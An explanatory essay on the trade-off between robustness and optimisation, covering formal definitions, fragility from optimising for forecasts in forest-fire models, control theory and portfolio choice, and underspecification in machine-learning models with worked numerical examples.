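# Robustness versus optimisation for a known target

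## What robustness means and how it differs from a high score

Robustness is a system's ability to keep doing its job when conditions change. Engineers apply the word to aircraft and power grids, biologists to cells and species, and computer scientists to programs that learn from data. People often contrast it with optimisation, which means making a system do as well as possible on one known target, such as a forecast, a set of operating conditions or a test score. The glossary entry *robustness* on Complexity Explorer, the Santa Fe Institute's teaching site, describes a trade-off between the two. A robust system usually has components that run below their best in some situations so that the whole can run acceptably in most, while a highly optimised system runs very well under certain conditions but becomes unusable when they change. People still disagree about how general this trade-off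 is.

Two invented systems, A and B, show the difference in numbers. Both do the same job, and both get a mark out of 100 for it. Under the target condition, the one their designers had in mind, A scores 98 and B scores 92. Under any other condition A scores 40 and B scores 85. If the target condition holds 95% of the time, A's average is 0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 40, or 95.1, and B's is 91.65. A is the better buy. The answer changes as the target condition becomes less common:

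| Share of the time the target condition holds | Average score of A | Average score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98 | 92 |
| 95% | 95.1 | 91.65 |
| about 88% | 91.2 | 91.2 |
| 80% | 86.4 | 90.6 |
| 50% | 69 | 88.5 |

A scores six points more than B when the target condition holds and 45 fewer when it does not. Their average scores are equal when the share of cases meeting the condition is 45/51, a little over 88%. A and B are the same machines in every row, and a designer may know that share only roughly. An evaluator who tests only under the target condition will see A score 98 and B score 92, and will choose A without seeing that it scores 40 when the condition does not hold.

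### Kitano's measure

The systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano gave a definition that later researchers have borrowed widely, among them *Conditional robustness analysis for fragility discovery and target identification in biochemical networks*. Robustness, for Kitano, is a property that allows a system to maintain its functions against internal and external disturbances. A disturbance (many papers write "perturbation") is any change that could impair the function in question: a broken part, a hot day, a mutation, an attack. Kitano also proposed a way to put a number on it:

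R = ∫ ψ(p) · D(p) dp, taken over all disturbances p in the set P

ψ(p) is the probability that the disturbance p occurs. D(p) is zero if the function fails under p, and otherwise the fraction of its undisturbed level that the system retains. For example, a cell whose energy supply drops by a fifth under some stress has a D of 0.8 for that stress. The integral adds up these fractions, each weighted by the probability of its disturbance. For a short list of disturbances, it is an ordinary weighted average.

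When the target condition has a 95% share and counts as "no disturbance", A's robustness is 0.95 + 0.05 × (40/98), or about 0.970, and B's is about 0.996. B is more robust even though A has the higher average score, because D compares each system with its own undisturbed level and so ignores A's six-point advantage there. A system that scored 30 everywhere would get a perfect 1, unless the evaluator set a floor below which the function counts as lost. Robustness is therefore not enough to recommend a system without knowing how well it performs undisturbed.

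The measure works best where a researcher can supply the probabilities. *Conditional robustness analysis* treats a disturbance as a change in the parameters of a biochemical model, and notes that researchers often compute the retained function by simulating the model. *Evolving Robust Gene Regulatory Networks* uses Kitano's formula to score simulated gene circuits that oscillate or switch between two states. In such work, the researcher decides what P contains and how likely each member is.

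Outside a simulation, those two inputs are often missing. *General Resilience to Cope with Extreme Events* (Carpenter, Arrow and colleagues, 2012) points out that the probability of a completely new event, such as the emergence of a particular new disease, is unknown. The probability of an event that has happened only a few times is poorly known, because there are few observations from which to estimate it. The paper's example of an event nobody foresaw is mad cow disease, which followed from changes in how farmers fed their animals. An unforeseen condition is a disturbance that nobody listed, gave a probability or tested for when the system was made, so it has no ψ(p). Giving every disturbance equal weight does not solve this, because someone must first decide which disturbances belong in P.

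Tieri, Castellani and Franceschi (2008), in *Towards an unifying perspective of the fundamental properties and structural principles*, a short paper on the immune system, observe that one can optimise a system's robustness in Kitano's sense once its purpose and environmental conditions are given. That makes the weighted list of disturbances a known target. A designer who maximises R has optimised for a forecast of disturbances, so the quality of the result depends on the quality of the forecast.

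### Stable against what, and by how much

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, do without the probabilities. The two philosophers wrote about machine learning, but the form of their definition is general. A claim of robustness has to specify what stays stable, what changes, over which range it changes, and how much movement is tolerable. The thing that must stay stable is the protected function. (Their own phrase is "robustness target", which has nothing to do with the target condition of the example above.) In symbols:

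for all m in D_M: d_T(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α_T

T is the protected function and M is the thing that changes. D_M is the range of changes considered, d_T measures how far T has moved, and α_T is the tolerance. The notation do(M = m) comes from research on causality and means that someone sets M to the value m rather than waiting for M to take it. The formula means that no change in the range moves the protected function by more than the tolerance.

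With a tolerance of ten points and a range that includes both kinds of condition, B is robust because it drops by seven, and A is not because it drops by 58. With a tolerance of five, neither is robust. If the range includes only the target condition, both are, trivially. None of these verdicts depends on the 95%, because Freiesleben and Grote treat every change within the range equally, so a single bad case defeats the claim however unlikely it is. Kitano's measure does take likelihood into account. If the target condition held 99.9% of the time, A's value would rise to 0.9994, and the collapse to 40 would barely affect it. The yes-or-no form is the safer guide for a function whose loss would be a catastrophe. It is also less informative, as it cannot rank two systems that both pass, and it moves all the difficulty into choosing the range.

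Other fields had defined robustness in much the same way earlier. The control engineers Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, give a definition that requires the user to specify the system, the property, the set of disturbances and the measure of invariance. A system can therefore be robust in one property but fragile in another, or robust to one set of disturbances but fragile to another. The physicist Lesne (2008), in *Robustness*, adds a time scale, because a feature that persists for an hour may not persist for a year. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), which proposes ways to assess robustness under the European Union's AI Act, reduces the matter to asking what is robust and what it is robust to.

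### Training data, test data and distribution shift

Many of the measurements on this subject come from machine learning. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples. In supervised learning, the most common arrangement, each example pairs an input with the right answer, such as an X-ray image with its diagnosis. An algorithm adjusts the model until its answers closely match those in the examples. The result is a trained model, which can take inputs that were not among the examples.

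Developers normally split their examples at random into three sets. The algorithm learns from the training data, and developers use the validation data to choose between its settings. They hold back the test data until the end, and the share of these examples that the model gets right is its test accuracy. Testing on held-back data guards against overfitting, in which a model has in effect memorised its examples, because memorisation doesn't help with examples the algorithm never saw.

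Testing a model on held-out data does not show how well it will perform if conditions change. The training and test data come from the same collection, so they share a distribution, meaning how often different kinds of input and answer occur. Test accuracy is a good estimate of performance on further data with that distribution. When the data in use have a different one, this is called a distribution shift. Freiesleben and Grote describe a model for grading diabetic eye disease that performed as well as certified ophthalmologists during its development. In clinics in Thailand, it could not grade many of the photographs at all because staff had taken them under poor lighting. Another model, for diagnosing pneumonia from X-rays, relied on incidental marks such as hooks at the edges of the images. This works as long as the hooks and the disease occur together, so a test set from the same hospitals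 will not reveal the problem.

The relation between symptom and disease can shift too. Dry cough and loss of smell were clear signs of COVID-19 in 2020 but less so by the end of 2022, after the virus had mutated, so a model trained on the 2020 cases would have given them too much weight. Some shifts are deliberate. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) distinguishes ordinary changes in the input from adversarial ones, where somebody modifies the input to mislead the model. According to the paper, robustness in both cases depends on whether performance stays within an acceptable tolerance under the specified changes.

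Freiesleben and Grote's running example is a hospital's model that detects COVID-19 from chest X-rays. In the formula, T is the model's accuracy, M is the source of the images, and D_M might be the five makes of X-ray machine in use at the hospitals that plan to adopt the model. Suppose (the figures are invented) that accuracy is 94% on the machine that produced the training data and that the hospitals will tolerate a loss of three points. Auditors run the unchanged model on images from each of the other four machines. If it scores 93, 92, 92 and 81, it fails because the last score is 13 points below 94, even though its average over all five machines is 90.4. The right tolerance depends on the use. Freiesleben and Grote accept much less change in performance in a tool for clinical decisions than in a filter for emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

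A sixth make of machine, which nobody has yet built, lies outside D_M altogether. The audit gives no verdict on it.

### Neighbouring terms

Generalisation, in the narrow sense, is good performance on new data from the same distribution as the training data. Freiesleben and Grote regard it as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. A model that fails on familiar kinds of data has worse problems than distribution shift, but good performance on them is not enough, because the model may still fail when the distribution changes.

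A robust system preserves its function but, unlike a stable one, not necessarily its state. Tieri and colleagues explain that it may do so by switching from one steady state to another, or even through instability. For example, unstable chromosomes give tumours a high mutation rate, which helps them resist chemotherapy.

Resilience has several meanings. Lesne calls a system resilient if it leaves its normal behaviour after a shock and later returns to it, and robust if it never departs far from that behaviour. She concedes that the distinction is thin, because a resilient system counts as robust if we tolerate larger deviations and observe it for longer. Woods (2015), a systems engineer, counted four uses of "resilience", one of them as a synonym for robustness.

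The essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb coined the term "antifragility" for getting better because of disturbances, as muscle does under moderate load. A robust system only has to avoid getting much worse when disturbed.

### Can a system be robust to the unforeseen?

Every definition above refers to disturbances, but in everyday speech people call a person or a coffee machine robust without saying against what. Freiesleben and Grote call this the single-place use and find it hard to work with because it leaves the range of situations open. Alderson and Doyle argue that unless one specifies properties and disturbances, calling a whole system robust can only mean that it handles its trade-offs well. Lesne reports a consensus that talk of robustness makes sense only once both are specified. But if robustness is always robustness to something named, then "robust to unforeseen conditions" looks like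 a contradiction, since naming the conditions would mean foreseeing them.

Carpenter and colleagues distinguish specified resilience, which protects a particular part of a system from a particular kind of shock, from general resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks of all kinds, "including novel and unforeseen ones". Their case for general resilience begins with the 2011 Honshu earthquake, which sent a 14-metre tsunami against seawalls designed for waves of at most 5.7 metres. The nuclear power stations behind the walls had backup diesel generators, but planners had placed them on the assumption that the walls would hold, and the water shut the generators down. Woods (2016), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, adds that such events surprise people because their model of the system and its surroundings was inadequate, not simply because the events were improbable.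 Better estimates of frequencies within that model would not have prevented the surprise.

The phrase "shocks of all kinds" is too broad if taken literally. Freiesleben and Grote reject universal ranges for machine-learning models because any given model will do worse on some distribution. They cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning method is superior across every possible problem. The same limit applies at least as plainly to seawalls. No system keeps its function under every conceivable disturbance, so anyone who calls one robust without qualification has a narrower set of disturbances in mind.

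That set can be defined by a rule for membership instead of a list, which resolves the contradiction. In *Robust Classification in ML*, Pichler and Tagliaferri (2026) count a classification as robust at a given input if it holds throughout some neighbourhood of that input, meaning for every input close enough to it. In a continuous space, such a neighbourhood contains infinitely many altered inputs, and a classifier that is robust in this sense withstands all of them even though nobody has listed them. Their definition accepts a neighbourhood of any size, so in practice much depends on how large it is. The words "for all m in D_M" in Freiesleben and Grote's formula also allow a rule to define the set.

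Engineers often define the class of disturbances by their effect and leave the cause open. A hospital generator that starts whenever the mains supply fails will work whether the cause is a storm, a sabotaged substation or a digger cutting the cable. It will also work for causes its designers never considered, provided they do not damage the generator as well.

Freiesleben and Grote's causal reading of robustness also supports this answer. On their reading, a system is robust if its protected function would stay within tolerance under the changes in the range, even if nobody ever makes those changes. Whether a bridge would survive a certain gust of wind therefore depends on the bridge and the gust, not on whether an engineer ever thought of that gust. Foresight, calculation and testing give people grounds for believing that it would survive. The relational definition limits what a claim of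 robustness can mean, while lack of foresight limits what anyone can know about it, and much of the dispute seems to come from confusing these two limits.

Even a rule that covers a whole class of events has a limit. "Waves of up to 5.7 metres" included waves from earthquakes that no one had imagined, but the 2011 wave was higher. The generators had been sited using the same rule, so they offered no protection beyond it. Designers can try to extend protection past such a limit without knowing which events they will face. Carpenter and colleagues list nine conditions that they expect to help, including diversity, reserves and modularity, the division of a system into compartments. A firebreak, for example, limits the spread of a fire whatever started it. They base the list on a reading of the literature on ecosystems and institutions and do not measure how much protection each condition provides.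 They also acknowledge that the breadth of general resilience makes it hard to define specific steps. Some of the conditions conflict with each other, as openness to trade and migrating species does with modularity.

When a disturbance falls outside the range a system already handles, it helps if the system can change its response. Woods calls this graceful extensibility, the capacity of a system to stretch when a surprise challenges its boundaries, and contrasts it with brittleness, a sudden collapse at those boundaries. His example in *Resilience is a Verb* (2018) is the mission controllers of the American space shuttle, who built up their skill at handling anomalies while expecting the next one to match nothing they had planned or practised for. Scharte (2024), in *The need for general adaptive capacity*, argues that simple systems consist of elements that cannot adapt to unexpected disruptions,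 and that only systems whose members can adapt are resilient at all. That is too strict as an account of robustness, since a thick wall cannot adapt but still stops many waves that no one predicted. The range of waves it can stop is fixed once it is built, though, and an engineer can calculate most of that range. No one can specify in advance the range of surprises a good control room can handle, so Freiesleben and Grote's formula cannot be used to certify it. The evidence that such a capacity exists comes from case studies of people who coped with surprises and of others who did not.

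## Why optimising for a known target can make a system fragile

The earlier example assumed that System A scored 98 under the target condition and 40 under any other. Optimisation does not have to cause such a drop, since a change that improves a system on its target may also improve it elsewhere, or make no difference there. But researchers have found several ways in which optimising can make a system fragile, and these differ in what goes wrong and how to fix it.

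### Protection goes where designers expect trouble

Anyone with limited protection will put most of it where they expect trouble. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, the physicist Jean Carlson and the control engineer John Doyle used a model forest to trace the consequences.

The forest is a 32-by-32 grid, and each cell either holds a tree or is empty. One spark lands on the grid. If it lands on a tree, the fire spreads between neighbouring trees until the whole connected cluster has burned. If it lands on an empty cell, nothing burns. The yield is the share of the grid that still holds trees afterwards, averaged over all the places where the spark might land. For example, if trees fill 90% of the cells and the spark burns 5% of the grid on average, the yield is 0.85.

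Extra trees add to the yield, but they also join clusters together and so make fires larger. When the planting is random, the yield rises with density up to a critical point, where a single cluster begins to extend across the grid, and then falls towards zero. A designer can do better by leaving cells empty in the right places, and which places are right depends on the sparks. Carlson and Doyle used a fixed spark distribution, concentrated in the upper left corner:

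P(i, j) = P(i) · P(j), where P(x) ∝ 2^(−[(m + x/N)/σ]²)

Here i and j are the coordinates of a cell and N is 32. The constants m and σ are 1 and 0.4 for i, and 0.5 and 0.2 for j. Each factor is the tail of a bell curve, so it falls off quickly. Compared with the edge, a spark is about 225 times less likely halfway across the grid in the i direction, and about 440,000 times less likely halfway across in the j direction.

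The algorithm starts with an empty grid and plants one tree at a time, always in the cell that gives the highest expected yield. This produces compact blocks of trees separated by lines of empty cells, which act as firebreaks. The blocks are small near the corner where sparks are most common and large far from it, because every firebreak takes up space but saves few trees where sparks rarely fall. Yields exceed 0.9. A randomly planted forest dense enough to make that possible would have a yield below 0.1, because almost any spark would burn nearly all of it.

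If the sparks instead fall evenly over the grid, most will land in the large blocks, because these cover most of the area. Carlson and Doyle report that the probability of a fire then increases with its size, whereas under the expected sparks large fires are rare. They do not give the yield that remains. The forest is also sensitive to mistakes in its construction, since a single tree in a firebreak can let fire spread into the next block. One extra tree in a random forest does not alter the distribution of fires, because a random forest has no firebreaks.

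A smaller case shows how much depends on the forecast. Two regions share one unit of protection, and the expected loss in each is the probability of a fire there divided by the region's share. The forecast gives the first region a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1. If the first region receives the share s, the total expected loss is

0.9/s + 0.1/(1 − s)

This is lowest when the shares are in the ratio of the square roots of the probabilities, √0.9 to √0.1, which is 3 to 1. The best split is therefore 0.75 and 0.25, and its expected loss is 1.2 + 0.4, or 1.6. An equal split has an expected loss of 2.0. (So does a split in direct proportion to the probabilities, which leaves the second region too exposed.)

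If the probabilities reverse, the optimised split loses 0.1/0.75 + 0.9/0.25, or about 3.73, while the equal split still loses 2.0. The optimised split loses 0.4 less than the equal split when the forecast is right and 1.73 more when it is reversed, so it does better on average only if the forecast is right more than about 81% of the time. With a more confident forecast of 0.99 and 0.01, the best split lowers the expected loss to 1.2, but a reversal raises it to almost 11. A region with a forecast probability of zero would get no protection.

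Carlson and Doyle's remedy, a common one in engineering, is to accept less than the peak yield by leaving the forest less dense, with more gaps. For instance, two empty lines side by side would still stop a fire if one cell in either of them held a tree, but the second line takes up space that could have grown timber. For the two regions, the equivalent is a split between the optimal and the equal one. Both measures reduce the damage from a forecast that is moderately wrong, but neither helps much if the forecast is wrong in every respect.

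The model shows that optimisation can produce this kind of fragility, but not how often it does. Carlson and Doyle call the model "at best remotely connected with forest management", but they see the same combination of high performance and extreme sensitivity in power grids, computer networks and living cells. Part of their case is that failure sizes in all these systems, as in the model, follow a power law, in which very large events are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. This is weak evidence for optimisation. Marković and Gros (2013), in *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature*, review three classes of model that generate such distributions, and only one relies on optimisation. None of the real data they plot, including the sizes of wildfires on US federal land, follows a power law over its whole range. Carlson and Doyle also regard the power law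 as the least important feature of their model.

### Optimising can use up margins

A safety margin requires some sacrifice and brings no benefit as long as conditions match the forecast. A designer who judges a system only by its performance under the forecast therefore has no reason to keep the margin. The best-known demonstration of this comes from control engineering.

A feedback controller measures a system and corrects it continually, as an autopilot does with an aircraft's pitch. This feedback loop is stable if deviations die away. If the corrections are too strong or too late, each one can overshoot by more than the last, and the loop becomes unstable. Stability margins measure how far the loop is from instability. The gain margin is the factor by which the strength of the response could change before the loop became unstable. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop could withstand,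 in degrees of a cycle.

For a linear system, engineers can calculate the controller that minimises a chosen cost function, usually a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared control effort. When the controller can measure the system's whole state, the result is a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), which has generous stability margins. *Re: question about robustness of LQR controllers* (Postlethwaite, 2000), an email to another engineer, gives these as an unlimited increase in gain, a reduction in gain of at least 50%, and a phase change of at least 60 degrees in either direction. The margins are a by-product of the mathematics, since the cost function contains no term for them.

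In practice, sensors are noisy and do not measure everything. The standard solution is to add a Kalman filter, which uses a model of the system to estimate its state from the available measurements. The regulator then acts on that estimate. With Gaussian noise (noise that follows a bell curve) and a correct model, the combination, called LQG, is again optimal. But Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, showed with a counterexample that LQG, unlike LQR, has no guaranteed margins.

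His system has two state variables, x₁ and x₂:

x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ + w

x₂′ = x₂ + u + w

y = x₁ + v

A prime denotes a rate of change, u is the control input and y is the only measurement. The random disturbance w has intensity σ, and the sensor noise v has intensity 1. Without control, the system is unstable. The optimal controller minimises the long-run average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so a larger q puts more weight on accuracy relative to effort. The optimal regulator gain is f = 2 + √(4 + q), and the optimal filter gain is d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

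Doyle then supposes that the real input is m times what the controller commands. The model assumes that m is 1, and an actuator 5% stronger than its specification would make it 1.05. Whether deviations die away depends on the roots of a polynomial, and the loop cannot be stable unless two of that polynomial's coefficients are positive:

1 + (1 − m)·d·f > 0

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)·d·f > 0

If q and σ are both 60, then d and f are both 10. The first condition fails once m reaches 1.01, and the second fails once m falls to 0.92. A controller that is optimal for the model therefore becomes unstable if the actuator is 1% too strong. If d and f are both 10,000, an excess of one part in a hundred million makes it unstable. Because d and f are always greater than 4, no choice of q and σ keeps this system stable with an excess of 6.25%.

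The noise and the gain error have very different effects because the calculation includes only the noise. The controller minimises an average over every value that w and v might take, so it handles them as well as any controller could. The model assigns no probability to an error in m, so the average leaves it out. In Kitano's measure, the noise belongs to the set P and the gain error does not. Doyle also points out that the margins shrink when the design penalises control effort less or assumes a larger disturbance, changes that engineers had often regarded as rough ways of improving a design.

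Doyle's counterexample shows that LQG controllers have no guaranteed margins, but many have adequate ones, and he advised checking them for each design. He also suggested making the filter deliberately suboptimal by designing it for fictitious noise. In his example, if this noise enters at the same point as the control input, increasing the noise intensity brings the margins closer to those of LQR, but the filter becomes worse at estimating the state under the real noise. Optimising can also preserve margins if the designer writes them into the problem, either as a constraint or by including a range of values of m, though Bode's integral limits how well any feedback controller can perform.

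### The optimum fits errors in the estimate

An optimised system can disappoint even when conditions do not change, because its designers had only an estimate of the target. The system they chose fits the errors in that estimate as well as the truth. Suppose that ten funds all have a true expected return of 5% a year, and that an analyst's estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 8.1%, so an investor who picks that fund will expect about 8.1% but earn 5% on average. With a hundred such funds, the highest estimate would average about 10%, while the fund's true expected return would still be 5%.

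The mean-variance theory of investment, which Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952, is vulnerable to this problem. An investor who follows it chooses the mix of assets with the best balance between expected return and variance. This requires the expected return and variance of each asset and the covariance of every pair, a total of 350 numbers for 25 assets and 1,325 for 50. The investor has to estimate all of them from past prices. The simplest alternative is to divide the money equally, which requires no estimates.

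DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared equal division with 14 optimising models on seven datasets. Several of the models were designed to reduce the effect of estimation error. They tested each model out of sample, on months not used in its estimates. None of the 14 was consistently better than equal division on Sharpe ratio (return above the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of returns), certainty-equivalent return (the riskless return that an investor would accept instead) or turnover. Estimation error more than cancelled out the gain from optimising. From simulations and calculations with parameters typical of US shares, they estimated that the basic model and its extensions would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal division with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

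Many researchers responded by trying to develop better optimising strategies, as Li recounts. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the original study with data up to 2023, which take in the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. For each strategy, they estimated the best portfolio from 120 months of returns, held it for one month, moved the window forward by a month and started again. They deducted trading costs of 0.5% of the amount traded. Their Sharpe ratios for the basic mean-variance model were as follows:

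| Assets | Optimised, scored on the data used to fit it | Optimised, scored on later months | Equal division, later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 US sector portfolios | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| 11 US industry portfolios | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| 9 international indexes | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 3 US market and factor portfolios | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 21 portfolios, mostly sorted by company size and value | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
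| 24 portfolios (the same with three more factors) | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.19 |

In the first column of results, the optimised portfolio beat equal division in every set. On later months, it did worse than equal division in the first four sets and better in the last two. Of these later differences, only the loss on the industry portfolios and the win on the set of 24 are statistically significant at the 5% level. More strategies beat equal division than in the original study, which Gelmini and Uberti attribute to more volatile markets, but none did so on every dataset and measure. Trading costs explain only part of the shortfall, because longer estimation windows cut those costs without producing a strategy that won throughout.

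More data is the obvious protection, provided that the old data still describe the present. Another is to give the optimiser less freedom. Gelmini and Uberti also tested the mean-variance model with a ban on short selling, so that no holding could be negative. The ban raised the Sharpe ratio in the first four datasets, for example from 0.14 to 0.25 on the US sectors, and lowered it in the last two, from 0.42 to 0.22 on the 24 portfolios. It helped where optimising had gone badly and hurt where it had gone well, so an investor would have to know in advance which case applied. Out-of-sample testing helps with that, but it becomes less reliable with repeated use, because a strategy that its inventor has adjusted until it wins on the usual datasets may simply fit chance patterns in them.

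### The target leaves behaviour elsewhere undetermined

A target can also be accurate and well measured but too weak to determine how the system will behave under other conditions. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models that do about equally well on held-back test data. Arbitrary details of the training then determine which of these models developers get.

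D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is a forecast of an epidemic. In the model, infected people pass on the disease at a rate β and remain infectious for D days on average. Early on, cases grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so the early data determine only that difference. If it is 0.3 a day, a β of 1.3 with a D of 1 fits the early data as well as a β of 0.4 with a D of 10. At the peak, however, about 3% of the population is infected at once in the first version and about 40% in the second. In their own simulations, the predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude, depending on the value from which the algorithm started its search.

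They then looked for the same effect in neural networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same images with the same procedure. Only the random seed differed, the number from which the computer generates all the random choices in training. They did something similar with 30 copies of a larger model, BiT, which had already learned from a much bigger collection of images. They then gave both groups stress tests, which are evaluations designed to probe a particular behaviour. Some used artificially degraded versions of the ordinary test images, and one, ObjectNet, used new photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy of the copies, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets:

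| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The fall in the averages is ordinary distribution shift. The figures in brackets are the evidence for underspecification. Copies of ResNet-50 that scored almost the same on the ordinary test differed about 24 times as much on pixelated images as they did on that test. On ObjectNet, the spread was only about twice that on comparable ordinary images. BiT's larger training collection improved every average but did not remove the differences between copies. On the degraded images, D'Amour and colleagues found no reliable correlation between a copy's ordinary accuracy and its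 accuracy under stress, so picking the copy with the best test score would not have helped.

The same happened with models closer to practical use. Ten versions of a network for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in their starting values for the last stage of training. Their accuracy varied more on photographs from a make of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set.

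#### Shortcuts

Underspecification changes how one should think about shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a cue that is correlated with the right answer in the training data but not necessarily elsewhere. The hooks in the pneumonia X-rays were such a cue. D'Amour and colleagues cite another, the ink that surgeons draw around suspicious skin lesions. A model that uses the ink gains information from the surgeon's judgement, so it can score higher on the test than one that uses only the skin. In such a case, optimising for the test score favours the wrong behaviour.

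In other cases a model can score equally well with or without the shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of the language model BERT, again with different seeds, to work out which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to. Their accuracy ranged from 96.0% to 96.5%. The researchers then tested the models on sentences in which the grammar settled the answer but the pronoun's gender might suggest a stereotype about somebody's profession. The correlation between a model's gender preferences and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Strong reliance on the stereotype was therefore not necessary for accuracy on the task, and developers could choose an equally accurate model that relied on it less.

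#### Recent models

Models newer than ResNet-50 and BERT have the same problem. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech-recognition model, Granite-Speech-2B, on 460 hours of clearly recorded audiobooks, repeating the process with six random seeds. On audiobook recordings held back from training, the six versions had word error rates (roughly, the percentage of words they got wrong) within 0.04 points of each other. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the version with the best audiobook score did worst.

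All six runs started from identical weights, so the seed could affect only the order of the examples and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. Most of the variation remained when Ginjala and colleagues turned dropout off in four matched runs, which suggests that the order of the examples was the main cause. They do not conclude this because they did not control every source of randomness in the hardware. An 8-billion-parameter version of the model showed the same pattern with three seeds (0.06 points against 2.66). Six runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, and both models come from the same family.

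Different products can also get similar scores while differing in how much they use the information they are given. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, gave leading models of the time multiple-choice questions from medical journals that combined a short case description with an image. On questions from *JAMA*, OpenAI's o3 scored 84.75% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 84.84%. Without the images, o3's score fell by 2.1 points and Gemini's by 9.9. On 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians had judged impossible to answer without the image, several models still got more than a third right without it, although guessing would give 20%. They may have remembered published questions or learned which diagnoses are common answers. Because the products differ in design and training data, and not only by chance, the comparison cannot show that underspecification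 caused the difference between o3 and Gemini. It does show that a buyer who relies on the score may miss such differences.

Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, wrote 40 cases in which a patient's account contradicted the clinical findings, for example by denying any alcohol use when blood tests indicated alcohol damage. GPT-5 abandoned 27% of its correct judgements when given the contradictory information, and DeepSeek 6%. An eight-billion-parameter Qwen model also abandoned 27%, and a version with additional medical training abandoned half (14 out of 28). The extra training was meant to improve the model's medical ability but seems to have weakened a skill that doctors need, although the numbers are small.

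A compressed Qwen model in the same study reversed its answer in only 5% of these cases. But in other tests it extracted very little of the relevant information from a noisy case history, so its low reversal rate was less impressive than it looked.

#### Making the target say more

More data of the same kind does not necessarily help with underspecification. When Ginjala and colleagues increased the training data from 100 to 460 hours of clean audiobooks, the variation between seeds grew by about a third. Adding less clean recordings, for a total of 960 hours, reduced the variation on most measures, though they could not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Training three times on the same 460 hours did not reduce it.

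D'Amour and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what a model must do in use, testing for it directly and building those requirements into the training. When several models share the best test score, developers can apply such requirements without necessarily losing accuracy. For example, a developer with 50 networks that have the same test score could keep the one that does best on a stress test. But choosing a model that meets one requirement doesn't ensure that it meets others. Among the 50 copies of ResNet-50, doing well on one kind of degraded image had no reliable correlation with doing well on another, so a developer who chose the best copy for pixelated images would have had no reason to expect it to handle motion blur better than the others.

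## Whether robustness must be paid for in performance

Most of the protections described so far reduce performance when conditions match the forecast. Firebreaks take up space that could hold trees, and System B scores six points less than System A under the target condition. The linear-quadratic regulator looks like an exception, since its optimal design also has wide stability margins. Some researchers nevertheless hold that a very robust system can never be very efficient. The relevant theorems are narrower than this claim, and experiments have found a loss of performance in some cases but not in others.

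### Hamant's claim

The French plant biologist Olivier Hamant claims without qualification that robustness requires giving up performance. In *Debunking the idea of biological optimisation* (2024), he writes that "high robustness is incompatible with high efficiency" and that plants are very robust because they are not very efficient. In *The Optimization Trap*, a 2026 interview on The Great Simplification, he defines performance as efficacy (reaching a goal) plus efficiency (doing so with few resources). He defines robustness as the capacity to remain stable and viable despite fluctuation, which is close to Kitano's definition.

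Hamant's slides *Pour une santé commune* (2025) list heterogeneity, redundancy, slowness and inefficiency among the sources of robustness in living systems. His 2024 article gives examples from plants, where many genes belong to families of similar genes, and organs grow to reproducible shapes even though their cells are arranged differently each time. Some plant control circuits are "incoherent", meaning that one signal both promotes and suppresses the same product. This may shield the product from outside changes.

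His main evidence that plants are not optimised is that photosynthesis captures less than 2% of the solar energy that reaches them. This shows that plants waste most sunlight, but not that wasting less would make them less robust. Testing that would require comparing plants that differ in efficiency. If water or nitrogen limits a plant's growth, capturing more light might not help it.

In another example from the slides, human enzymes work best at 40°C, but the body keeps them at 37°C. This gap is also consistent with optimisation if the temperature varies. Suppose (the figures are invented) that an enzyme's activity is 100 at 40°C and falls by 4 for each degree below that and by 20 for each degree above. A body that spends half its time two degrees above its average temperature and half two degrees below would get an average activity of 76 if it centred on 40°C and 92 if it centred on 38°C.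 An engineer who optimised for the whole range would therefore choose an average temperature below the enzyme's peak. Hamant's examples count against the idea that evolution maximises output under one fixed condition, but they do not show that it fails to optimise over the range of conditions organisms meet.

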